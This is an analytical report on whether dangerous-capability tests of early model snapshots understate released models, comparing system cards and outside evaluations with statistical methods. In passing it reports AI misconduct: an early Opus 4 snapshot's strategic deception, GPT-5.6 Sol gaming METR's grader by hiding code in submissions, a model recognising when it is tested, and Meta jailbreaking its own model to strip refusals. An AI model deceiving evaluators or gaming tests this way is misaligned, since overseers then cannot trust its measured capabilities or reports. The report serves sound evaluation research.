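Anthropic uses the best attempt in some tests, but in a test of unusual biological problems it treats the average score as the fairer measure, because an attacker would have no way of knowing which answers were right. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on this test and Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37. When graders counted only the best of 30 answers to each question, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.74.

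Better tools can make an even larger difference. In one autonomy test, the model has to speed up code that performs heavy calculations. With a new scaffold (the program that manages the model's work on a task), Opus 4.6 made the code 427 times faster. That is more than double its speedup with the standard set-up, and well above the 300-fold threshold that stands for 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its tools had kept the model from using capability it already had.

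An earlier snapshot with the new scaffold might therefore have outscored the final model with the standard scaffold, much as a non-final o3-mini with better tools outscored the launch candidate.

### Why one card cannot fill the gaps in another

Comparing scores from successive cards gave an estimate of o1's late improvement, but it does not work well for Anthropic's human trials because the grading can change. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that people planning a biological weapon with the help of 3.7 Sonnet scored about 2.1 times as high as people without it. Three months later, Anthropic gave the figure for the same model as 1.53, more than a quarter lower, because Deloitte had updated the grading rules.

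Other reported scores shift by smaller amounts between cards. On a hand-graded test about biological weapons, 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions according to its own card and 18 according to the next. In a trial where trained biologists wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, those using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 according to its own card and 0.61 according to the Opus 4.6 card. Such changes may not reflect real differences between snapshots.

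### Models judged against a stronger one

The summaries in several 2026 system cards compare a new model's capabilities with those of a stronger one. In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of the company's most capable model. In June, it reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5, compared with its Opus and Mythos models. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

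This kind of comparison can still hold if the released model scores slightly differently from the snapshot, and it is more reliable the further the snapshot scores below the stronger model. If the stronger model scores 75 and a snapshot of the new model scores 60, the new model could gain 10 points before release and still score lower. If the snapshot had scored 70, the same gain would put the new model ahead.

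The comparison also depends on how accurately testers measured the stronger model. If they underestimated it because they used an early snapshot, they may accept a new model based on a faulty standard. A model that is weaker overall can also be better at one dangerous task. The snapshots of 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all varied in their strengths.

Comparing Fable with Mythos does not measure the gap between earlier snapshots and a released model either. Anthropic builds both products on the same weights, so a difference in their scores reflects what the safeguards block, not the effect of further training.

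System cards can mislabel the model or setting that produced a result. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the labels on figures in three sections from Mythos to Fable. It also corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than maximum effort, so giving a model more time to reason does not always produce its best result.

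### Conduct and capability

An early snapshot can behave worse than the final model without being more capable. The most severe misconduct described in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, came from earlier versions. According to the Opus 4 card, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early snapshot engaged in more strategic deception than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying the snapshot. Yet the snapshot was less capable than two older Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. Anthropic attributed most of the deception to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which later training largely corrected. Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the final model, but judged from similar tests that it behaved roughly like other released models.

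## What have other developers and outside testers found?

Outside testers often receive a model before its training has finished and have little time to work with it. A low score may mean that the snapshot was weaker than the released model, or that the testers had not yet learned how to get its best performance. The UK's AISI made the clearest public measurement of the gap between versions in 2026, when it had two versions of Claude Mythos Preview attempt the same simulated cyberattacks. The newer version completed one attack twice as often as the older version, and completed another that the older version had failed to complete. Most of the other outside tests and company reports give scores for only one version.

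### METR's test of an early o1

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested an earlier snapshot of o1 on multi-step tasks in virtual computer environments. OpenAI reports in the o1 card that the model seemed to do worse than a public model when METR used a simple scaffold. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, for instance by letting o1 choose among six options at each step. With the adapted scaffold, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, and about as well as people given two hours per attempt. The comparison with Sonnet was uneven because Sonnet still had the simple scaffold.

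METR did not regard this result as a good upper limit. It judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly, and it had no information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. The model also solved a task that required working out the rules of a complex environment by experiment, which METR had never seen a public model do.

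Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and that 70% of its 60 failures are spurious. Fixing the faults would give it a fair attempt at 42 more tasks, so it could score anywhere from 40 to 82. If the released model then scored 60, nobody could tell whether the extra 20 points came from later training or from better use of the tools.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes that test AI models, had similar trouble with an early version of o1. It made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, which the institutes took steps to work around. It also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. The mistakes would tend to make the test understate the released model's capabilities, while the missing safeguards could make it overstate the score ordinary users would get. The American institute has since become the Center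 for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Why METR's later measure gives no gap for o1

METR went on to measure models, o1 among them, in a different way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They measure length by how long the task takes a person. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve of this kind to a model's results:

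P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which P is 50%), and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon for o1 is not comparable with METR's first result. People given two hours per attempt fail at many tasks, so a model can match their success rate without having a two-hour time horizon. The testing had also changed. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per task on three sets of tasks, with a scaffold that METR again modified slightly for o1 and o1-preview.

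Time horizons can also make a moderate improvement between snapshots look very large. For example, a model with a horizon of 8 hours succeeds on 50% of 8-hour tasks. If further training raises that to 80%, and we assume b = 1 for simplicity, the new horizon h satisfies 8/h = 0.25, so the horizon quadruples to 32 hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR first chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set and checks the runs for cheating. If the developer produces a better snapshot in the meantime, METR has to repeat much of this work or publish a result for the older one.

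### Better access to GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, outside testers could get much better access. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final snapshot and a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer restrictions. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness, the kind of information METR had lacked when testing o1.

METR does not give separate scores for the two versions, so its results can't be used to compare them. They do show how uncertain a test of the final snapshot can be. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the grader would check. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

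| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these three figures a robust measurement, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. An earlier snapshot would have to be far weaker than the released model to cause an error that large.

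Cheating could also distort a comparison between snapshots. If late reinforcement learning made a model more likely to exploit faults in a test, more of its attempts would count as failures, because METR's usual method treats cheating as failure. The measured time horizon could then fall even if the model had become more capable, much as refusals can hide an improvement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

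### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected partners so that they could secure important software. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports AISI's pre-release tests, which included two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" involves operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment.

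AISI later received a newer snapshot and reported the test results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in both rounds of testing.

| Cyber range | Earlier snapshot | Newer snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Never completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

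The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's partners received the newer snapshot, so the results compare an earlier snapshot with a version that people outside Anthropic used. The newer snapshot scored 30 points higher on both ranges, so testing only the earlier one would have understated the released model's capabilities. With only ten attempts per version, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

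AISI does not explain what Anthropic changed between the snapshots. The underlying skill may have improved only modestly, because a long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

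Extra attempts could have made up for the earlier snapshot's lower success rate on The Last Ones. At 30% per attempt, it would complete the attack at least once in three independent attempts about 66% of the time, slightly more often than the newer one would in a single attempt. Extra attempts would have helped less on Cooling Tower, where AISI had no success to extrapolate from. But AISI noted that the earlier snapshot got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in that range, so its failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Better general hacking skills may have been all it needed to get further.

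Counting the steps a model completes can give more warning than counting only completed attacks. The earlier snapshot completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, so testers could see that the snapshot often got far into the attack even when it failed. AISI does not give an average for either snapshot on Cooling Tower.

Neither range had active defenders, and neither penalized the model for setting off alarms. The scores measure how well the model could attack small, weakly protected networks once it had a way in, and the gap could differ against a well-defended target.

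AISI also has a set of shorter hacking tasks, but these had become too easy to show much late improvement. An expert would need at least eight hours for each of the six longest, yet Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Two snapshots could therefore both score 100% on these tasks and still differ widely on a cyber range.

### Two versions under one name

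Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the "early" version of Mythos Preview, which came from an internal snapshot, from the stronger "April" version that partners received. For a while, people discussed both under the same name. Some critics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their claim was nearly true of the early version, which some of the published tests had used.

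Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, so the April version improved on it by roughly four months of ordinary progress.

This estimate is much rougher than AISI's. The 90% confidence intervals overlap, at 3–13 months for the April version and 1–5 months for GPT-5.5. The two versions of Mythos Preview were also given different tests. For example, Microsoft's test of defensive work used the early version, while the ExploitBench results came from the April one. Epoch AI therefore has to compare the versions through other models' scores, and part of the apparent gap may come from the difference in tests.

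METR's published time horizon for Mythos Preview also comes from an early version. METR added the result to its list on 8 May, a month after partners had received the stronger version. It labelled the result "early", which helps readers avoid mistaking it for a measurement of the model in use.

### What xAI discloses

xAI names the version of a model it tests but does not publish scores for more than one version. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that all of xAI's evaluations used a near-final snapshot. For the dangerous capability tests, xAI removed the safeguards, and the model solved 30% of the hacking challenges in CyBench and answered 54.5% of the text-only virology questions correctly. The card does not specify how xAI removed them. xAI could have switched off the input filters and left out the safety instructions it normally places before each conversation, but the model had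 also learned to refuse during training. If the tested snapshot retained that training, refusals may have lowered the scores.

By April 2026, xAI had moved to testing the final version. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives results for the deployed snapshot unless it states otherwise, and describes the dangerous capability scores as "pre-mitigation", meaning before safeguards. Grok 4.20 scored 53% on CyBench and 54% on the virology test, while the older Grok 4 scored 43% and 55%. Comparing two releases cannot show what the last weeks of training added to either.

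Outside testers of Grok 4.20 had only an early snapshot. They looked for ways past its refusals, mainly in areas of catastrophic risk, and tested it for deception and scheming. xAI does not publish their scores or say how much training followed. The amount of later training matters particularly for refusals, because xAI uses reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests to adjust what the model declines. That training may have fixed weaknesses the testers found or introduced new ones that were not in the snapshot.

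### What Meta and Google disclose

Meta says in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) that it tested training snapshots and launch candidates at regular intervals. It ran its chemistry and biology tests on the final snapshot where possible and used a helpful-only version where refusals would have distorted the result.

Meta treats the helpful-only version as an upper limit, but this version had still learned from some safety data that Meta could not remove, and it refused a noticeable share of the most sensitive tasks. Meta therefore added a jailbreak to the model's instructions and excluded any remaining refusals from the scores. The model then gave answers that could help an attacker on 10 of 15 chemical tasks and 8 of 16 biological ones. It had no tools in these tests, so Meta regards the results as a lower limit on what a fully equipped model could do.

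Meta gives one Muse Spark score for each of these tests, but labels some of the scores in two ways. The summary table lists 88.4% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge and labels its results as Muse Spark "as-is". The detailed chart lists the same 88.4% for the helpful-only version. The scores on two DNA design and assembly tasks also appear under both labels. These are most likely single results with inconsistent labels, so they should not be taken as evidence that the two versions performed equally well.

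The Meta AI assistant's answers are a poor guide to Muse Spark's underlying knowledge. The model scored 49.7% on SecureBio's virology test, well above the expert baseline. SecureBio had marked 63 of the 101 text-only questions as questions a model should refuse. When Meta asked these as open questions, the assistant refused 86.7% of them, or about 55. Filters and other protections contribute to that figure, so it does not isolate the effect of late training on the model's weights.

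Meta also gave early snapshots to a small percentage of its users before the general release, with safeguards against chemical and biological misuse already switched on. For those users, the snapshots were the released model, so the preliminary tests were the relevant ones, even if the final version later scored higher.

Apollo Research tested a near-launch snapshot of Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had studied. Meta found signs that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities.

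Google assesses its models against Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way, according to Google's 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI cites a score of 0% from that report on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test in which a model has to complete an entire attack. Muse Spark also scored 0%, although it solved 70% of the separate hacking challenges that Meta set it. A score of 0% is weak evidence that a later snapshot will fail, as Mythos Preview showed on Cooling Tower.

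The table lists what a reader can calculate from each test.

| Model | Tester | Versions with published scores | Can a reader calculate the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | METR | Earlier snapshot; later time horizon on a different scale | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | No separate scores for the final and "railfree" versions | No |
| Mythos Preview | AISI | Earlier snapshot and the one partners received | Yes, on two cyber ranges |
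| Mythos Preview | Epoch AI | Early and April versions, partly on different tests | Only roughly |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | Near-final snapshot | No |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | Final snapshot | No |
| Muse Spark (chemistry and biology) | Meta | Final or helpful-only, one score per test | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro (CyScenarioBench) | Google | One score | No |

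## Are the reported gaps larger than the error of the tests?

Some of the reported gaps are too large to be due to chance, such as o3-mini's fall from 92% to 0% at ordering synthetic DNA. Most of the other gaps in OpenAI's system cards are between two and seven percentage points, on tests that often have a few hundred questions or fewer. Few gaps of that size are clearly larger than chance would produce, and differences in tools, test sets or reporting may have caused some of them.

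### The standard error of a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. Another sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. If two versions score p and q on n questions each, the standard error of the difference is

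SE = √[ (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n ]

Deep research scored 62% on 350 virology questions without safety training and 55% with it:

√[ (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 350 ] = 0.037

The standard error is about 3.7 points, so the 7-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 14 points.

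That is weaker evidence than it would be if the virology test were the only comparison, because the cards contain many. Someone who makes 15 independent comparisons between equally good versions has a 54% chance of finding at least one gap that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined a public ranking of nine models on MMLU and corrected for comparing all 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were then no longer statistically significant.

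### Comparing the versions question by question

The formula treats the two versions as if they had answered different questions, but they answered the same ones and probably found many of the same ones hard. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this with McNemar's 1947 test. The test sets aside every question that both versions got right or both got wrong, and counts only the "flips", the questions that only one version got right. If the versions are equally good, each flip is equally likely to favor either one.

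If a share f of the questions flip and the gap is d, the standard error becomes

SE = √[ (f − d²) / n ]

If the answers to 20% of the virology questions flipped between right and wrong, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the gap would be 3.0 standard errors. If 40% flipped, the standard error would be 3.4 points and the gap would be 2.1 standard errors. OpenAI does not publish the number of flips, so readers cannot tell which estimate is closer.

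Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's own score. For the virology test that is 2.6 points, which makes the gap about 2.7 standard errors. The two versions of deep research therefore probably differed on this test, although this does not show that refusals caused the difference.

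Comparing two versions question by question can also show that a gap could easily be due to chance. The launched o3-mini answered about five more of the 108 ProtocolQA questions correctly than its pre-mitigation version did, but the published scores don't include how many questions flipped between right and wrong. If only five flipped, all in favour of the launched version, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If 25 flipped, 15 in favour of the launched version and 10 against, the figure would be about 42%.

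Two models can also get the same score by answering different questions correctly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with compressed copies of themselves and found 145 cases where the model and its copy had identical scores. In 128 of these, they had got different questions right.

### How many questions a test needs

The two versions of o1 differed by 2 points on ProtocolQA, or about two of its 108 questions, and by 3 points in machine learning competitions, or about two of the 75. The standard error is between 5 and 6 points for ProtocolQA and about 7 points for the competitions, so neither result shows which version was better.

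Testers can work out in advance how many questions they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap d at the usual 5% level, when both versions score near 50%, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / d²

For a 5-point gap, this gives about 1,570 independent questions per version. The table shows the smallest gap that some of OpenAI's tests could detect with the same reliability. The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb. All the figures assume one result per question and scores near 50%, where chance has the largest effect.

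| Test | Questions or tasks | Smallest detectable gap, versions treated separately | Smallest detectable gap, question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning competitions | 75 | 23 points | 16 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 19 points | 13 points |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 11 points | 7 points |
| Repairing software faults | 477 | 9 points | 6 points |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 1,520 | 5 points | 4 points |

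o1's estimated gain of five to seven points in software repair after its near-final snapshot is close to this limit. The gain is 1.6 to 2.2 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, and 2.2 to 3.1 by Wang's rule. It is probably real, but its size is uncertain by several points.

A large number of questions can also make a test seem more precise than it is if the questions are closely related. BioLP-Bench has 800 questions, but they come from only 11 laboratory protocols, and a model that misunderstands one protocol may get many of the questions about it wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

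Failing to find a gap doesn't show that there is none. Singh argues that anyone who calls two versions equivalent should first state the largest difference they would accept, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. The number of questions this takes depends on how often answers flip between versions, not on how hard the test is. At the flip rates typical of compressed models, showing that two versions are within 2 points of each other takes about 2,160 questions on MMLU but about 750 on GPQA, a harder science test. OpenAI made this kind of claim when it judged that its near-final results still applied to the released o1, but it didn't state the largest difference it would accept in the system card.

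Both versions of deep research scored 90% on the 1,520 hazardous biology questions. Even allowing for rounding, that is good evidence that their true scores on such questions are within about three points of each other. The two versions of o1 differed by 2 points on ProtocolQA, but that result is compatible with either version truly being ahead by nine points.

### Variation between questions and between attempts

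A language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so its score depends on luck as well as on the choice of questions. OpenAI calculated the confidence intervals in the deep research card by resampling attempts while keeping the questions fixed. It warns that this can make the intervals too narrow, especially on very small tests. Intervals that are too narrow make a gap look more certain than it is, though they don't change its size.

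Suppose a model always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right. Resampling its attempts gives a confidence interval of zero width, but the standard error from the choice of questions is 5 percentage points. Wang says it is incorrect to base intervals only on resampled attempts when the test is meant to measure a general ability.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. NIST, the American standards agency, notes in its summary of the work, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider range. Resampling attempts is enough to show whether a released model scores higher than an earlier snapshot on a particular set of 350 virology questions, but showing that it is better at virology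 also requires allowing for the choice of questions.

The choice of questions matters less when testers compare very similar versions question by question. Wang studied two training runs that started from the same snapshot and found that variation between questions added only about a sixth as much error as variation between attempts. In such cases, extra attempts are very useful. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive snapshots raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues likewise found in *Signal and Noise* (2025) that averaging over snapshots reduces the random variation between training steps. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

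AISI compared two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on only two simulated networks, with ten attempts per version on each. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 3 successes against 6 on The Last Ones would occur about 37% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 0 against 3 on Cooling Tower about 21% of the time. The figure for both results together is about 7%. These figures account only for chance in the attempts, so they can't establish whether the newer version would also do better on other networks.

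Simple formulas may miss other sources of error, such as the wording of the prompts or the choice of grader. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found the standard errors in typical published evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small. If the 3.7-point standard error calculated for the virology test were too small by that much, the correct figure would be between 6 and 9 points, and the 7-point gap would be unremarkable.

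### Differences in tools, test sets and reporting

Adding test questions reduces random error but doesn't correct a comparison that favours one version. OpenAI gave the pre-mitigation deep research model extra tuning for the hacking and software tests, which raises that version's score and makes safety training appear to have reduced capability more than it did. Adjusting the tools only for the released model would have the opposite effect.

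Web access can distort a comparison in the same way if only one version has it, because that version can score higher by finding answers online without being more skilled. When the launched deep research model could browse, it solved 56.8% of college-level hacking challenges in one attempt. The figure fell to 39% after OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online.

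*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends scoring every version the same way. It allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance, if testers document each change. It also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, typically 20–30% of the total. This prevents testers from fitting the prompts to the test, but it leaves fewer questions for the comparison. With 30% of the virology questions, or 105, the standard error of deep research's 7-point gap would be 6.8 points instead of 3.7.

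Changes to a test between system cards often make the newer model's gain look too large. OpenAI repaired faults in a few hacking challenges before testing o3-mini, and says the older scores for o1 and GPT-4o may be too low because of those faults. It also corrected the grading of some tasks based on its engineers' code changes, and estimates that earlier models might have scored 1–5 points higher with the correction. The human baseline on ProtocolQA, the experts' consensus score, also changed from 57% in the o1 card to 54% in the deep research card. Scoring rules alone can have a very large effect, as when Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's text and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

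Selective reporting can hide a gap or make the overall results misleading. In its chart of agent tasks, OpenAI plots only the higher of the scores from o1's two versions, so the gap between them isn't visible. Anyone who reads the bar as the released model's score may overstate that score but cannot understate it.

OpenAI left out some post-mitigation results because of refusals, and these are the results where the released model's measured score would have fallen furthest. An average of the published gaps therefore understates how much safety training lowered measured scores. The gaps missing from deep research's persuasion tests could be in either direction, so the effect of leaving them out is unknown.

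### What a card would have to publish

At a minimum, a card would need to give both versions' scores on the same edition of each test, the number of questions and attempts, the scoring method, and the number of times each version refused. It would also need to identify the snapshot behind each score and list any differences in tools, settings or safeguards. Readers could then calculate the gap and a rough standard error.

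For a more precise comparison of two versions, Miller recommends publishing the difference between their scores with its paired standard error, and the correlation between their scores. Singh and Wang ask for the results on every question. Developers have good reason to keep questions about weapons private, but they could publish how many questions only the first version got right and how many only the second got right without revealing the questions. With one attempt per question, those two counts are enough for McNemar's test. If the questions come in groups, the card should also give a clustered standard error.

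Testers could also run the same snapshot twice and publish the difference, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with two samples from one model. A gap between two snapshots that is no larger than this difference is not evidence of a change. If the developer intends to treat the versions as equivalent, it should state before the test the largest difference it will accept.

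## When is testing an earlier snapshot conservative?

A test of an earlier snapshot can show that the released model is below a danger threshold, but only if the score leaves room for what the test may have missed. The model may have improved after the test, the testers may not have brought out everything it could do, and chance may have lowered the score. A developer can rule out the danger if the earlier score stays below the threshold after it adds an allowance for each:

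S + g + e + 1.645 × SE < T

S is the snapshot's score, g is the growth in underlying capability between the test and the release, e is the elicitation shortfall, SE is the standard error of the score and T is the threshold. An allowance of 1.645 standard errors leaves about a 5% risk that chance lowered the score by more than that amount.

The formula assumes that testers have already corrected the score for any refusals.

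### A test that fails the condition and one that meets it

Suppose the threshold is 75 and a snapshot answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, so the allowance for chance is 8.2 points. The developer expects the model to gain up to 8 points before release and thinks the testers missed up to 10 points. The developer then improves the elicitation and adds 300 questions.

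| | First test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 56 |
| Allowance for later growth | 8 | 8 |
| Allowance for elicitation shortfall | 10 | 4 |
| Allowance for chance | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Total | 76.2 | 72.1 |
| Below the threshold of 75? | No | Yes |

The improved test can rule out the danger and the first test cannot, even though the first test's raw score is lower, at 25 points below the threshold.

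The extra questions account for the whole difference. Better elicitation raised the score by 6 points and reduced the shortfall by 6, so the two still add up to 60. The work was still useful because the developer has now measured 6 points that it previously had to guess. If the true shortfall had been 20 points, the work would probably have exposed the error in the developer's estimate.

While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could handle a million, and had to rerun its tests of Opus 4.6. AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks to compare them over time, and warns that the results understate what they can do.

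The growth allowance is the hardest of the three to justify. The allowance for chance follows from the number of questions, and testers can reduce the shortfall by working harder on the snapshot they have. Growth comes from training after the test, so the only direct way to measure it is to test the later model. A developer can at least calculate how much growth its result leaves room for. In the example, the first test leaves room for 6.8 points and the improved test for 10.9.

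### How much growth to allow for

Past gaps between snapshots vary too much to set a standard allowance. DeepSeek-R1 gained less than 2 points in mathematics in its last stage of training, while the newer snapshot of Mythos Preview had a success rate 30 points higher than the older one on each of AISI's simulated attacks. An allowance of 8 points would have covered the first gain but not the second.

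A developer can also extrapolate from its own snapshots. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic based its decision partly on trends during training. But a trend through a few noisy scores is uncertain. If four evenly spaced snapshots score 40, 44, 47 and 50, the average gain is 3.3 points per interval. With a standard error of 5 points on each score, the true gain could be as high as 7 points. Extrapolation also assumes that the remaining training will resemble the training so far, which is doubtful if the developer is about to begin a new stage.

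The pace of progress across the field is another guide, and that pace has increased. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. On METR's success curve with b = 1, a model that solves half the tasks in a test would solve about 54% after a month of progress at the 4.7-month pace and 58% after a little over two months. An 8-point allowance therefore covers roughly two months of progress at that pace.

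Progress within one model's development can be much faster than this. On the same assumptions, the rise from 3 to 6 completed attacks in 10 attempts corresponds to more than eight months of progress, yet AISI published the two results in April and May. The eight-month estimate is very uncertain, and a long simulated attack may not follow the same curve. Epoch AI's comparison of the two versions gave about four months of progress. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimate of what leading models can do.

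An allowance that worked for older models may also be too small for new ones. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined the results of hundreds of tests into one capability score and fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores over time. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the period. If growth late in a training run had sped up by the same factor, an 8-point allowance would have to grow to 15 to 34 points, and even the improved test in the example would fail. Nobody has shown that growth within training runs has sped up this much, and the lines depend on few models and few tests hard enough for Mythos Preview. Still, a developer that bases its allowance on last year's gaps needs a reason to think this year's are no larger.

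### Helpful-only versions

Testing a helpful-only version mostly solves the problem of refusals, but testers still need to allow for later capability gains unless that version has had the same late capability training as the released model. Without that training, it can be weaker than the released model. This is one possible reason the final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 outscored their helpful-only versions on the influenza task.

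For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for red teaming, human trials and the automated tests related to CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic did not compare this version directly with the final model but expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities. If the earlier version understated the final model's CB-1 capabilities, the error would have mattered little, because Anthropic already treated Mythos 5 as having reached that threshold and added safeguards accordingly.

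The comparison mattered more for CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below this threshold but called that "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". If the earlier version tested in the human trials was weaker than the final model, the trials made this conclusion look safer than it was.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing the same skills with a harmless task. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Because the final model had no reason to refuse a beneficial task, Anthropic could use it instead of the earlier version. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one. Anthropic considered this result the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single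 test. The other trials used different tasks, so the result does not show that the final model was more capable than the earlier version.

Developers can also remove the refusals from the release candidate itself, as the developers of Apertus 1.5 do. The altered model has had all the late training, although removing the refusals may damage some of its abilities.

Readers can easily miss which snapshot a developer tested. In the summary of its risk tests for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it ran all of them on the final snapshot, but it explains in the detailed section that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

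### The highest of several scores

If a developer uses the highest score from several snapshots, chance will tend to have raised that score. Suppose six snapshots are equally able and their scores have independent standard errors of 5 points. The highest score will be about 6.3 points above their true ability on average. It will be too low only if all six errors are negative, which happens about 1.6% of the time. The developer could then drop the separate allowance for chance, because that allowance already accepts a 5% risk of a score that is too low.

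Taking the highest score from six snapshots protects less against underestimating a model when the snapshots all answer the same questions, as they usually do. If those questions happen to be unusually hard for the model, all six scores will be too low, including the highest.

The highest score also doesn't reflect any growth after the last snapshot tested. If the released model is 8 points better than all six snapshots, their highest score will be below its true ability about 71% of the time. Chance tends to inflate the highest score, but rarely by enough to replace an allowance for growth.

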